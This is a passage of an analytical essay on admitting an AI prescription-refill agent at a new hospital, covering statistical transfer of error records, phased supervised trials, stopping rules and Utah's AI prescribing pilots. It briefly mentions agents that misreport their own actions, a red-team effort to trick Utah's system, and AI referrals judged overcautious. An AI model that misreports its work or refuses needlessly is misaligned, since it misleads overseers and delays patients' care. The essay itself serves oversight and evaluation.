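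Running ten times as many tasks at Hospital A barely narrows the interval, but spreading the original 10,000 tasks over ten hospitals lowers its upper end by more than 40%. The last row shows that even if Hospital B knew everything about every other site, its own rate could be nearly five times the typical rate, and only cases at Hospital B could rule that out.

The result depends heavily on the 0.8. Waymo's injury crash rates in its five cities have a standard deviation of only about 0.22 on this scale, some of which is chance. Using 0.22 instead of 0.8, the interval from a single site would reach only 0.42%. However, Waymo's cities may differ less than hospitals do, because one company prepares and runs the cars in every city, while each hospital sets up its own agent.

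These variances also give a rough check on the discount factor. A log rate estimated from k errors has a variance of about 1/k, so a variance of 1.33 corresponds to about three-quarters of an error. At Hospital A's error rate, that is about 375 tasks, or a factor of 0.04. With Waymo's spread, the factor would be about 0.34. So 0.05 seems a sensible starting point for an agent whose tools and rules Hospital B has had to rebuild, and the hospital should check whether its decision would change at 0.01 or 0.3.

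A vendor with a single customer can't show how much results vary between sites, so it has no evidence against a pessimistic assumption about that variation. Ten sites with two errors each would give a rough idea, provided the vendor reports them separately. Hospital B can then discount each record separately, and could give more weight to one from a hospital that uses the same records system. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) describes versions of the power prior that estimate a separate discount factor for each source while sharing information among them.

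### When a record applies in principle

A discount factor combines every difference between two hospitals into one number. Sometimes Hospital B knows what the difference is and can correct for it. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) sets out when such a correction is legitimate. It calls a result transportable if the old site's findings, together with what can be observed at the new site, determine the answer there. The theory concerns treatment effects, but the reasoning also suits error rates.

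Their first example is a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York, where people are older. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, one can take the effect for each age group in Los Angeles and average the effects using New York's ages. For the refill agent, the equivalent is:

expected error rate at B = sum over patient types of (error rate at A for that type × share of B's requests from that type)

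Hospital B, which has three times as many patients with failing kidneys, could use this reweighting to predict 40 errors in 10,000 from Hospital A's 20. The reweighting is valid only if the agent is as accurate with each type of patient at Hospital B as it was at Hospital A, which Hospital B can't confirm by counting patients.

The choice of patient types can also go wrong. In Pearl and Bareinboim's second example, researchers recorded language skill, which is related to age, but not age itself. If New Yorkers differ from Los Angeles residents only in their language skill at a given age, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged and reweighting would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, some adjustment is needed. The recorded data can look identical in both cases.

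Hospitals could easily make this mistake. Suppose Hospital A identified patients with failing kidneys from its problem lists, and 1,000 of its 10,000 requests came from them. Hospital B has just as many such patients, but its doctors put only half of them on the list. Reweighting by the list would give a forecast of 15 errors in 10,000 requests instead of 20. The right forecast is still 20 because the patients are no healthier, and it is higher if the agent relies on the list.

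A third mistake is to reweight by something the agent influences, such as whether it asked the patient a follow-up question. Hospital B can't know how often the agent will ask one until it is running there.

Pearl and Bareinboim track these assumptions with a selection diagram, which uses arrows to show what affects what and markers to show which parts might work differently at the new site. If Hospital B marks only the mix of patients, it can reweight Hospital A's error rates to match its own patients. If it also marks the laboratory tool, which affects errors directly, Hospital A's error rates are not enough, and Hospital B needs local evidence about requests that depend on laboratory results. If it has to mark everything, nothing transfers. Omitting a marker amounts to claiming that the part works the same way at both sites, so the vendor should have to defend each omission. Pearl and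 Bareinboim remark that researchers would rather list what might go wrong than state such claims openly, since explicit assumptions invite criticism.

Weighting can't account for patients who have no counterpart in the old record. Suppose 10% of Hospital B's requests are for children and Hospital A treats only adults. The formula requires an error rate for children, which Hospital A's record doesn't contain. If the agent is as good with adults as before, the record is consistent with any overall error rate at Hospital B from 0.18%, if the agent never errs with children, to just over 10%, if it always does. Hospital B may reasonably guess that the rate is near the bottom of that range, but that guess wouldn't be based on the record. It should test children's requests separately or leave them with the pharmacists.

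### Cautious bounds when the mix of cases changes

Engineers who assess nuclear safety software face a similar problem. They test a shutdown system on thousands of simulated emergencies, but the emergencies that occur in service may come in different proportions. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, derived a bound that holds whatever the failure rate for each type of case. It applies to tests without any failures:

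upper bound ≈ 3 × the largest value of (future share of a type ÷ number of tests of that type)

The 3 again comes from 95% confidence. The formula assumes that all the remaining risk is in the type of case with the fewest tests relative to its share of future cases, because the tests don't rule that out. The formula needs at least three tests of that type.

In one example, a system passes 3,000 tests, of which only six are of one rare type. If future use matches the tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1%. If the rare type grows from 0.2% of cases to 10.2%, the bound rises to 4%, even though the system hasn't changed or failed a test, because six tests provide little evidence about a type that now makes up about a tenth of cases. Passing 300 more tests of that type brings the bound down to about 0.22%.

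Hospital B could use this method on its own trial. Suppose the agent handles 1,500 requests without a serious error, 15 of them for lithium. The bound is 0.2%. Then a psychiatric clinic opens next door and lithium rises from 1% of requests to 10%. The bound becomes 3 × 0.10/15, or 2%. The hospital could have prevented this by including 135 more lithium requests, for a total of 150, which is far fewer extra requests than making the whole trial ten times longer would require. So a trial should include extra cases of any type that may become more common.

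Hospital A's full record doesn't qualify, because it contains 20 errors. But the method would suit a rarer failure that never occurred there, such as sending a prescription to the wrong patient.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, ask the more practical question of how much further a system can operate after a period without accidents before the risk of an accident becomes too high. They use conservative Bayesian inference. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that in this method the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the calculation takes the worst result from all the priors that fit them.

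An assessor who thinks a system is 82% likely to have no dangerous fault can be 95% confident that it will run without an accident for as long again as it already has. At 92%, the next accident-free period can be five times as long as the last, and at 50%, only a fifth as long. These periods are measured in tasks, so they pass faster as a vendor adds hospitals. If the vendor adds them at a steady rate, an assessor at 92% who has seen one accident-free year can be 95% confident about only the next year and a half or so.

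Bishop and colleagues state that their model is guaranteed to hold only if neither the system nor its use changes. Moving the system to Hospital B changes its use, so the model may no longer hold. They suggest that an old record can still count if there are convincing reasons to think the change makes things no worse, which the winter and summer example assumes. Their method also gives no confidence after a single accident, so it is better suited to failures that should never happen than to ordinary refill mistakes.

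### Where the formulas break

These calculations treat each request as an independent test, but real requests come in clusters. If Hospital B's 300 requests come from 60 patients with five each, and the agent tends to repeat its mistakes with the same patient, they provide much less information than requests from 300 different patients would. A common correction divides the number of requests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 requests count as 100 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 3%.

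Test designers can account for related cases by treating each cluster of them as one unit. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risky behaviour by workplace agents, calculates its margins of error by resampling its 76 source tasks whole, because cases from the same task are related. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) sets cautious bounds that allow for doubt about whether tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that if the tests may be related and the software certainly has some fault, a very long run without failures can eventually reduce the confidence an assessor can justify. This is presumably because such a run is also evidence that the tests keep repeating one another.

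Unnoticed errors do more damage because they make the record look better. If reviewers catch only a fraction s of serious errors, the rule of three becomes 3/(s × n). Pharmacists who catch half of them would need 3,000 tasks with no detected serious errors, instead of 1,500, to show a rate below 0.2%. The fraction can also differ between hospitals. Suppose Hospital A's pharmacists caught 80% of serious errors, so the 20 they found represented 25 actual errors, while Hospital B's pharmacists catch 50%. With the same true error rate, the agent would show 12 or 13 errors in 10,000 at Hospital B and would seem to have improved.

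The log must also record what kind of error occurred. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that records counting failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. A refill log has this defect if it counts needless referrals and dangerous approvals together. Salako and Muhammad's calculations also assume that someone has correctly judged every case.

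Finally, the agent may change. If the vendor replaces the model after 200 of Hospital B's 300 clean tasks, only the last 100 are direct evidence about the new version, and the bound rises from 1% back to 3%. Hospital B can treat the old version's tasks like a record from another site and discount them. At a factor of 0.5, the 200 tasks count as 100 and the bound is about 1.5%. Hospital B then has to discount Hospital A's record twice, once for the change of hospital and once for the change of model. If each factor is 0.05, Hospital A's 10,000 requests count as 25.

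## Admitting an agent to a new site and checking it again

Hospital B now has to decide which tasks the agent's record justifies permitting. It should start with low-effort steps that can't hurt anyone, so that it catches most faults before a patient depends on the agent. The plan below assumes that Hospital B receives 200 refill requests each working day and that a pharmacist takes three minutes to review one.

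| Step | Cases | Pharmacists' time | Hospital B goes on if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain the record | Hospital A's 10,000 requests | Little | The log covers every decision and names the version |
| List the differences | None | A few meetings | It has fixed, excluded or planned a test for each one |
| Replay old requests | 600 | 12 hours | It can explain and prevent every dangerous approval |
| Silent trial | 2,000 over two weeks | 15 hours | The tools work and no new kind of dangerous approval appears |
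| Supervised trial | 1,600 | 80 hours | There are at most three serious errors |
| Permission, with every approval checked by the next working day | 1,000 | 50 hours | There are at most two serious errors |
| Permission, with random audits | 10 a day | 10 hours a month | The audits stay within limits set in advance |

The pharmacists spend about 160 hours before the random audits begin, roughly a third of the time they would need to check 10,000 decisions.

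### The record and the differences

Hospital B should ask for a log of every decision, including refusals, referrals and actions that Hospital A's system blocked. Each entry needs to show the date, the type of patient, the exact version of the model and instructions, and whether anyone checked the decision. Without the versions, Hospital B can't tell whether the agent it is buying made the 20 serious errors.

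A vendor may offer a percentage instead. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the 91% agreement rate from Doctronic's first five months, but not the number of cases. The true rate could plausibly be from 84% to 95% if physicians reviewed 100 recommendations, or from 89% to 93% if they reviewed 1,000.

The hospital then lists what differs between the two sites and decides whether to fix each difference, exclude the requests it affects, or test it. It can fix the rule about recent doctor's visits by rewriting the instructions, and it can exclude children, whom Hospital A never treated. But it has to test whether the agent notices when the laboratory system is down. The usual mistake is to list only differences that appear in documents, which would miss the pharmacists' unwritten rule about lithium.

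The list should also include where the agent gets its information. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract, Doctronic's AI reads a photograph of the medicine's label, checks a national prescription network, and asks the patient about side effects, other medicines and recent tests. A hospital agent would read the patient's chart, so a good track record in Utah would be weak evidence that it could find a kidney result in one. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record.

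### Replaying old requests

Hospital B gives the agent 600 requests that its staff closed during the past year. Half are a random sample, and half come from higher-risk groups, such as patients with failing kidneys or patients on blood thinners. For each request, the hospital restores the chart to its state when the request arrived. Otherwise, the agent may read a later note such as "refused, potassium too high" and look far more careful than it is.

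The old decisions aren't always right, so two pharmacists judge every case in which the agent and the original pharmacist disagreed. They don't know which decision was the agent's. They also judge some of the agreements, because the agent and the original pharmacist could have made the same mistake. Judging 60 cases of each kind takes the 12 hours in the plan.

The replay also gives a rough error rate for Hospital B's own staff, which is a fairer standard for the agent than perfection. If pharmacists approve one dangerous refill in 300, rejecting an agent that approves one in 1,000 would leave patients with the worse option.

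### The silent trial

Live charts are often half-finished, unlike the old charts used in a replay, and a replay won't include a laboratory outage on a busy Monday. In the silent trial, the agent processes live requests for two weeks while pharmacists make all the decisions as usual. The hospital removes the agent's permission to send anything and confirms that an attempt to send fails. If the agent and the pharmacists disagree on 10% of 2,000 requests, judging those 200 cases and 100 of the agreements takes 15 hours.

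The trial stops being silent if a busy pharmacist can look up the agent's answer. The pharmacist's decision is then no longer independent of the agent's, and the agent will seem more accurate than it is. A silent trial also can't test the agent's questions to patients, because asking a patient about dizziness may change what she does. The Massachusetts hospitals could run Epic's sepsis model silently because it only read records. Utah's prescribing pilots, which rely on a conversation with the patient, began with supervised work instead.

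### The supervised trial

In a supervised trial, the agent drafts each decision and a pharmacist reviews it before anything reaches the patient. Hospital B can use Hospital A's log to choose which patients to start with. At Hospital A, the agent made 11 serious errors in 1,000 requests for patients with failing kidneys, and 9 in 9,000 requests for everyone else. Leaving out the kidney patients therefore halves the expected error rate, from 0.2% to 0.1%.

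Hospital B starts with refill requests from adults who have healthy kidneys, have seen a doctor in the past six months, and want the same dose of a common blood pressure or cholesterol medicine. Suppose these make up 100 of the 200 daily requests.

A short trial is weak evidence, even if the agent makes no mistakes. The table shows the chance that an agent gets through without a serious error:

| True rate of serious errors | 100 tasks | 300 tasks | 1,500 tasks |
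|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 22% |
| 0.2% | 82% | 55% | 5% |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | Almost none |
| 3% | 5% | Almost none | Almost none |

At this volume, an agent with a 1% error rate would approve a dangerous refill every day, yet it would complete 100 test tasks without an error 37% of the time. One such agent in 20 would complete even 300 tasks without an error. A 300-task test can also barely distinguish an agent with a 0.1% error rate from one with a 0.2% error rate.

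Suppose the hospital's medication safety committee won't let the agent send prescriptions if its rate of serious errors could be as high as 0.5%. The committee plans a trial of 1,600 requests. The agent passes if it makes at most three serious errors. An agent with a 0.5% error rate would pass about 4% of the time, and one with a 0.1% rate would pass about 92% of the time. The trial takes 16 working days.

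Hospital A's record could shorten this trial, but not by much. Without the record, Hospital B needs about 1,550 requests to support the claim if the agent makes three errors. Counting Hospital A's requests for patients with healthy kidneys at a discount factor of 0.05 reduces that to about 1,230, which saves 16 hours of pharmacists' time. The factor is partly a guess, so Hospital B may as well run the full trial. The record has probably been more useful for choosing which patients to start with.

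The pharmacists should open the chart as well as read the agent's summary. In Utah, the physicians used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. In 9% of cases they could see that something was missing and wanted more, such as laboratory results. But a reviewer who sees only the summary won't know about a hospital admission the agent overlooked.

### Stopping rules

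The committee writes down what will stop the trial before it begins:

- **One case is enough** if the agent renews a medicine for the wrong patient, changes a drug or dose, misses a condition that requires a person, or misreports its own actions.
- **The fourth serious error** ends the trial, because the agent can no longer pass.
- **A tool failure** pauses the trial until the tool works again.
- **Needless referrals** don't stop the trial, but the committee reviews them if they exceed 30% of requests, since they would refill the queue.

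Conditions that require the AI to hand a case to a person are useful here because reviewers seldom disagree about whether they were met. Two doctors may disagree about whether a renewal was wise but still readily agree that the patient said she was pregnant. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists several such conditions for Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines. The AI must hand over the case if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person.

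After a stop, the hospital finds the cause, fixes it and restarts the count at zero for every task the fault could have affected. People will be tempted to continue the old count, or to decide that the fourth serious error was only moderate. To prevent this, the person who grades the errors shouldn't know how many the agent has already made.

Any pharmacist on duty can stop the agent, but only the committee can restart it. The governing body grants the agent permission on the medical staff's advice, as it grants privileges to a surgeon. The vendor explains faults and proposes repairs but has no vote.

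### Permission for named tasks

Hospital B's permission should name the agent's version, the medicines, the eligible patients, the longest supply it may approve, the hours when someone answers its referrals, and an expiry date, because "may handle refill requests" is too broad. Doctronic's contract similarly lets the AI renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a published list, but doesn't let it change the treatment.

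For the next 1,000 requests, the agent sends approvals to the pharmacy itself, and a pharmacist at the hospital checks each one by the end of the next working day. This step is the first to test the agent without anyone correcting its drafts before they go out. It is acceptable only for medicines where a day's delay in finding a mistake is unlikely to cause serious harm.

Each new group of patients or medicines then needs its own supervised trial. Patients with failing kidneys shouldn't be the next group, because the agent made serious errors in 1.1% of their requests at Hospital A, and an agent with that error rate would almost never pass Hospital B's trial. For these patients, the agent can draft refills while pharmacists make the decisions.

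Permission can also widen without anyone deciding it should. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, has warned in *JAMA Health Forum* of "scope creep", in which vendors change a tool significantly after a buyer has accepted it, and the new version gets less scrutiny than the first. This may soon happen on a small scale in Utah. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found many of its referrals overcautious. That could help patients, but the 91% agreement rate came from the more cautious version. Physicians should review the extra approvals as a new task.

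### Utah's phased pilots

*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review, January 2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The contract at the time was less strict and set a single count of 250 patients.

The state has since adopted the stricter rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group now advances separately after 250 prescriptions, and only with the office's approval. The original drug list has nine classes, so if these are the groups, the company needs 2,250 reviewed prescriptions to advance them all. The company received 2,317 requests from January to September. If the AI recommended renewal for 72% of them, as it did in the first five months, there were about 1,670 renewals across the nine classes. Some common classes may have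 reached 250, but drugs that prevent blood clots probably haven't, since they make up only five of the list's 192 entries.

Even a single group of drugs can include a dangerous one that is easy to miss. Flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause fatal ones, was in the same class as ordinary blood pressure medicines. Under the new rule, 250 good renewals of those medicines could have exempted flecainide from advance review too. The state has removed flecainide from the list, along with butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

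The pilot has moved slowly. According to KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*, when the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in April, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill, and it declined to end the pilot. Seven months after launch, the pilot had almost certainly passed 250 patients but was still in its first phase, so reaching that count didn't move it forward automatically.

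Other checks have run alongside the physicians' reviews. At about three months, an update from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents. An outside team that tried to trick the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, adds that an independent evaluation has begun and that the state has tightened its requirements on health records.

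Doctronic's agreement with Utah ran to October 2026. The state may grant up to two 12-month extensions, but neither is automatic. A hospital elsewhere would also need to settle whether it could legally use the agent before admitting it. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws technically don't let AI programs handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own rules, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

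Utah approved three more health pilots in October (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). Nolla Health, one of the state's newer participants, has an AI that issues first prescriptions for acne. The table compares its three stages, as described in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), with the terms for the two companies that renew prescriptions.

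| Pilot | Review before release | Review of every case afterwards | Later sample | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, original contract | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | Measures named, but no pass marks |
| Doctronic, revised terms | First 250 prescriptions in each medication group | Not restated | Not restated | State approval for each group |
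| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Agreement above 98%, then above 99% |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients, by two physicians | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly | 10% a month, plus every escalation or side effect | 95% agreement, no serious adverse events, written state approval |

The later agreements are an improvement because they set pass marks. Without a pass mark, the parties could disagree about whether the results were good enough. Press accounts can't replace the written terms. Fierce Healthcare describes Doctronic's second phase as a check of 10% of cases, but the contract requires a review of every case.

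A pass mark for agreement can be set higher than the rate at which doctors agree with each other. Legion may have at most four disagreements in its first 250 requests, which means about 98% agreement. At 91% agreement, Doctronic's AI would have had about 22 disagreements, and at 97%, the figure that counts a second physician's opinion, it would have had seven or eight. According to the state's slides, though, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If two careful doctors agree on only 91% of cases, an agent can reach 98% only with easier cases or more lenient reviewers.

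Agreement also treats all disagreements alike. Legion's four disagreements could be needless referrals or dangerous renewals. Nolla's separate limit on serious adverse events is better, although the 100 patients in the first stage are too few to test it. If 1% of patients would suffer such an event, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none in that stage. The chance of seeing none in another 500 patients is under 1%.

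Hospital B's trial may be harder to pass than any of these. In Doctronic's data, 13 renewals raised safety concerns, or about one in every 180 requests. If Hospital B counted all 13 as serious errors, an agent with that rate would have about a 2% chance of passing. Some of the 13 may have been too mild to count.

### Reviewers who approve without looking

All these trials depend on reviewers who notice mistakes. On the first day, a pharmacist opens each chart and checks the kidney results. After a few hundred correct drafts, she may read only the summary, and later only the drug's name. The software can encourage this if approval takes one click and disagreement requires a written explanation.

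Suppose four pharmacists share the 100 daily reviews, and the agent makes one serious error in 1,000. Each pharmacist then sees an error about once in 40 working days, so most will finish the 16-day trial without seeing any. If they report no errors, nobody can tell from the results whether the agent is excellent or the pharmacists were approving everything without looking.

Planted cases can separate the two. The hospital adds 40 drafts that it knows to be wrong to the 1,600 real ones, and the software blocks the planted drafts from reaching a pharmacy. Airport security uses the same method when software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The best source of planted drafts is the agent's own mistakes from the replay, with the patient's details changed. Pharmacists know that planted cases exist, and the software identifies each one as soon as they have decided on it.

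If the pharmacists catch 30 of the 40, their catch rate is 75%, with a plausible range of 59% to 87%. Three serious errors caught in the trial would then suggest that the agent made about four. To support the same claim about the agent, the hospital would need about 2,130 requests instead of 1,600. If the catch rate is much lower, the hospital should repair the review process before judging the agent.

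The hospital should use these results to improve the process, not to rank the staff. Each pharmacist sees only about ten planted cases, and punishing people for missing them would recreate the problems of punitive peer review. Planted cases also test only whether people catch the errors someone thought to plant, and crude ones will make reviewers seem better at catching errors than they are.

Review times are an easier way to detect inadequate review. If most approvals take 15 seconds, or pharmacists don't open the chart, they can't be doing the work that the trial assumes. Hospital B can also have pharmacists decide some cases before they see the agent's draft, which takes longer but prevents the draft from influencing them.

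### After admission

Random audits should cover a fixed number of cases, because a percentage gives too few when volume is low. Doctronic received about 260 requests a month, so a 5 to 10% sample would be 13 to 26 cases. If 1% of decisions were dangerous, a sample that small would include no dangerous decisions in roughly four months out of five. Hospital B audits 10 approvals a day, or about 200 a month, and separately checks a few refusals and referrals.

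A control chart helps Hospital B decide whether a run of errors is more than bad luck. The chart plots a result over time, with limits that chance alone would seldom cross. For rare errors, the hospital can plot the number of audited cases between one serious error and the next, and investigate if that number falls below 200. An agent with a steady 0.1% serious error rate would cause a false alarm about once in two and a half years. If the rate rose to 1%, the alarm would come after about 216 audited cases on average.

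That is still about a month, in which the agent would have made around 22 serious errors. The hospital also needs signals that cover every case, even if they are less direct. If the agent normally approves 72 of its 100 daily requests, chance will rarely take the count below 59 or above 85. A sudden rise to 90 could mean that the laboratory tool has started returning empty lists, and someone could check for this the same afternoon.

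Patients tend to welcome dangerous approvals, so complaints are a poor way to find them. Pharmacists outside the hospital are better placed to notice them. Doctronic's contract requires a label on every AI renewal and gives pharmacists a direct way to refer a renewal to a physician. Hospital B could do the same, and could also search each month for patients who were admitted soon after the agent renewed their medicine.

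Some events need a response before a chart shows a problem. In Utah's pilots of AI that diagnoses and treats, companies must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and every case then goes back to human review. Hospital B needs a similar rule, with enough pharmacists on call to take over the agent's work.

The agent's permission should expire after 12 months at most, the longest first term Utah allows. An expiry date helps only if the hospital might actually refuse to renew. None of the 12,854 clinicians in the study of OPPE lost privileges because of OPPE data alone, so Hospital B should state in advance which results would end or narrow the agent's permission.

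### Changes that restart the checks

Some changes should send the agent back to an earlier step before the permission expires.

| Change | Steps to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model | Replay, silent trial, supervised trial |
| New instructions or refill rules | Replay and supervised trial of the requests they affect |
| New or reorganised tools, or a new records system | Replay with the new tools, then a silent trial |
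| New group of patients | List of differences, replay and supervised trial for that group |
| New medicine or wider permission | Replay and supervised trial for that task |
| Tuning to reduce referrals | Replay of past referrals, then supervised review of the new approvals |
| Different reviewers, or fewer of them | Planted cases |

A replay is especially efficient after an update. Hospital B runs the old and new versions on the same 1,000 requests, and its pharmacists judge only the decisions that differ. If there are 30, two pharmacists need three hours. The hospital should first run the old version twice, because the same agent can decide the same request differently each time. If those two runs differ on 25 requests, then 30 differences between the old and new versions is about what the hospital would expect without an update.

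If the versions agree on nearly everything, Hospital B can count much of the old version's local record and shorten the new supervised trial. It should still run the trial, because the 1,000 old requests may not include a situation in which the new model fails.

None of this works if the vendor updates the agent without telling anyone. The contract should require notice before any change and let the hospital keep the old version while it tests the new one. Under its proposal to Utah, Doctronic would update its system regularly and use clinical outcomes to train it, which could improve the system but also make the early reviews less relevant. Hospital B can also run the same 50 test requests every night and investigate if the answers change more than usual.

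### Tasks the agent rarely performs

If Hospital B receives two flecainide requests a month, the agent would need twelve and a half years to complete 300 of them, and the vendor will have replaced the model many times by then. The hospital can instead permanently require a pharmacist to approve every request. Reviewing both requests takes only six minutes a month, and rarer tasks would take even less review time.

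The hospital can still look for faults. It could replay about 120 flecainide requests from five years of old charts, and staff can write test charts for the most dangerous situations, such as a recent heart attack. Results from other hospitals can supplement this evidence, as they do for a surgeon who seldom operates at Hospital B.

It may be reasonable to count two medicines together if whether a renewal is safe depends on the same facts for both. Lisinopril and ramipril, two closely related blood pressure drugs, both require a check of kidney function and potassium, so experience with one is decent evidence about the other. Flecainide requires different checks, so no number of lisinopril renewals can show that the agent makes them.

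## Who should do the checking, and how sites should share results

Hospital B's plan takes about 160 hours of pharmacists' time before the random audits begin. If 1,000 hospitals each followed it, they would spend 160,000 hours, or about 80 years of one pharmacist's work, and would repeat much of it whenever the vendor replaced the model. Some of that effort is surely wasted, because a fault in the model would be present at all 1,000 hospitals. Several groups therefore want a central body to do part of the checking for everyone, but they disagree about how much each hospital would still have to do itself.

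### Licences with local privileges

The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, argue that this system is a poor fit for generative AI because one model can do many jobs. They propose licensing clinical AI roughly as states license doctors and nurse practitioners.

Under the proposal, as Penn LDI summarises it, a new federal board would ideally examine an AI on specified competencies and then require a supervised pilot, a kind of residency, at accredited health systems. The licence would state which functions the AI may perform, for which patients, and with how much autonomy. Each hospital's AI committee would then check how the AI worked there and grant local privileges within the licence. The committee could revoke a privilege or switch the AI off if local results fell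 below a threshold. The board would rerun updated tests every year and keep a public database of models it had disciplined.

This proposal is the closest to how hospitals admit surgeons, and it gives Hospital B a clear role. Its weak point is the annual test, because a vendor could replace the model the week after it passed. The licence would have to cover a particular version and lapse, or at least trigger a new test, when that version changed.

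Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026) want more central authority. Under their proposal, as Bergman described it to Penn LDI, Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight. Developers' fees would fund the office, and its certificates would bind the states. An AI would first have to match the median human score on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination, plus any relevant specialty exams. Leading language models have beaten typical candidates on such questions for several years, so the exams would probably exclude few products. The main test would be a supervised period in which human clinicians review a set number of the AI's cases in a working clinic. The licence would then last one or two years.

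Bergman says the licence would cover a defined scope "in that setting", and gives a rural clinic as the example. If "that setting" means one clinic, the next clinic would need its own supervised period. If it means rural clinics in general, the first clinic's record would count in full at all the others, which would answer Hospital B's question without any evidence from Hospital B.

In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial published with Bressman's article, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) welcome the flexibility of licensing but call the proposal a "clever thought experiment" with critical details missing. They expect some central regulation will still be needed, because someone must assess a model's specific dangers before anyone uses it. They also doubt that liability for errors will be easy to settle, or that boards like those for doctors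 would have the expertise to judge AI. Bressman's group proposes that the supervising clinician and the hospital be liable for higher-risk functions, with the developer taking over liability as the AI becomes more autonomous.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, accepts the word "licensure" only in a narrow sense. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), the AMA's October framework defines it as authorisation for a system to work "in a defined clinical capacity", not a licence to practise medicine. This authorisation is close to what hospitals call a privilege.

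### The model Act

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses that drafts bills for states to copy, has posted one that would license the company instead. The *Clinical AI Services Act* would have a state license an "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider" to deliver care through AI. The first licence would be provisional and normally last two years. The company would get a full licence once the state found that its AI performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human clinician.

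Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a nearly identical text from a policy group, gives the reasons. Shortages and long waits already harm patients, and people will use AI for medical care anyway, so it is better that they use it within a regulated system. The Act does include real safeguards, since a company would need malpractice insurance, a medical director and a plan for closing down, and would have to report serious near misses as well as injuries.

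The Act's rules on trust transfer, though, are much more generous than any hospital's. If a company holds a full licence in one state, the next state must license it too, without a new provisional period, unless the first state's rules protect patients materially less well, the company is in trouble there, or it wants wider powers than it had there. The second state may add reasonable conditions, but it doesn't have to review any local cases. In the terms used for Hospital A's record, this is a discount factor of 1. The Joint Commission, by contrast, allows no exemption from FPPE for documented experience.

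The Act also gives hospitals no part in the checking. A hospital could presumably still refuse to buy the service, but a patient who used it from home would have only the state's review to rely on. The state would have 90 days for that review, which it could extend by 30 days for an ethics review. If it missed the deadline, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence for up to 90 days, provided it swore that it met the minimum requirements. During that period the state could cap the number of patients or confine the service to certain places, but those limits wouldn't apply to consenting patients with severe or multiple chronic conditions if a physician referred them, even though an error is likely to harm them more than it would most patients.

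Any new rule that materially narrowed what these companies may do would need approval from two-thirds of an advisory board appointed by the governor. The aim is to stop doctors from using regulation to protect their incomes. But there is usually little evidence of harm at first, as with Christopher Duntsch, and a regulator who needs a supermajority may have to wait for more evidence before acting.

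### The case for central checking

Small hospitals are the best argument for a central body. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies, issued joint guidance in 2025 on the responsible use of AI. It asks each hospital to set up an AI committee, test tools on its own patients and workflows before use, and keep monitoring them. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, note that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and that many of these are rural and short of money. Such a hospital is likely to buy a standard product and trust the vendor. In research they cite, 61% of hospitals that used AI had tested its accuracy locally, and only 44% had tested it for bias on their own data.

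A small hospital would have too few cases, even with a skilled pharmacist and plenty of goodwill. At 50 refill requests a week, it would need 32 weeks to complete the 1,600-request supervised trial in Hospital B's plan.

Palmieri and colleagues also object to the duplication. They say that hospitals rely on state licensing agencies instead of assessing every physician's competence from scratch, and that no such agency exists for AI. This is only half right, because hospitals rely on the state for the licence but still decide which privileges to grant and must review every newcomer's work. The comparison supports a central check of what all sites share, followed by a shorter local one.

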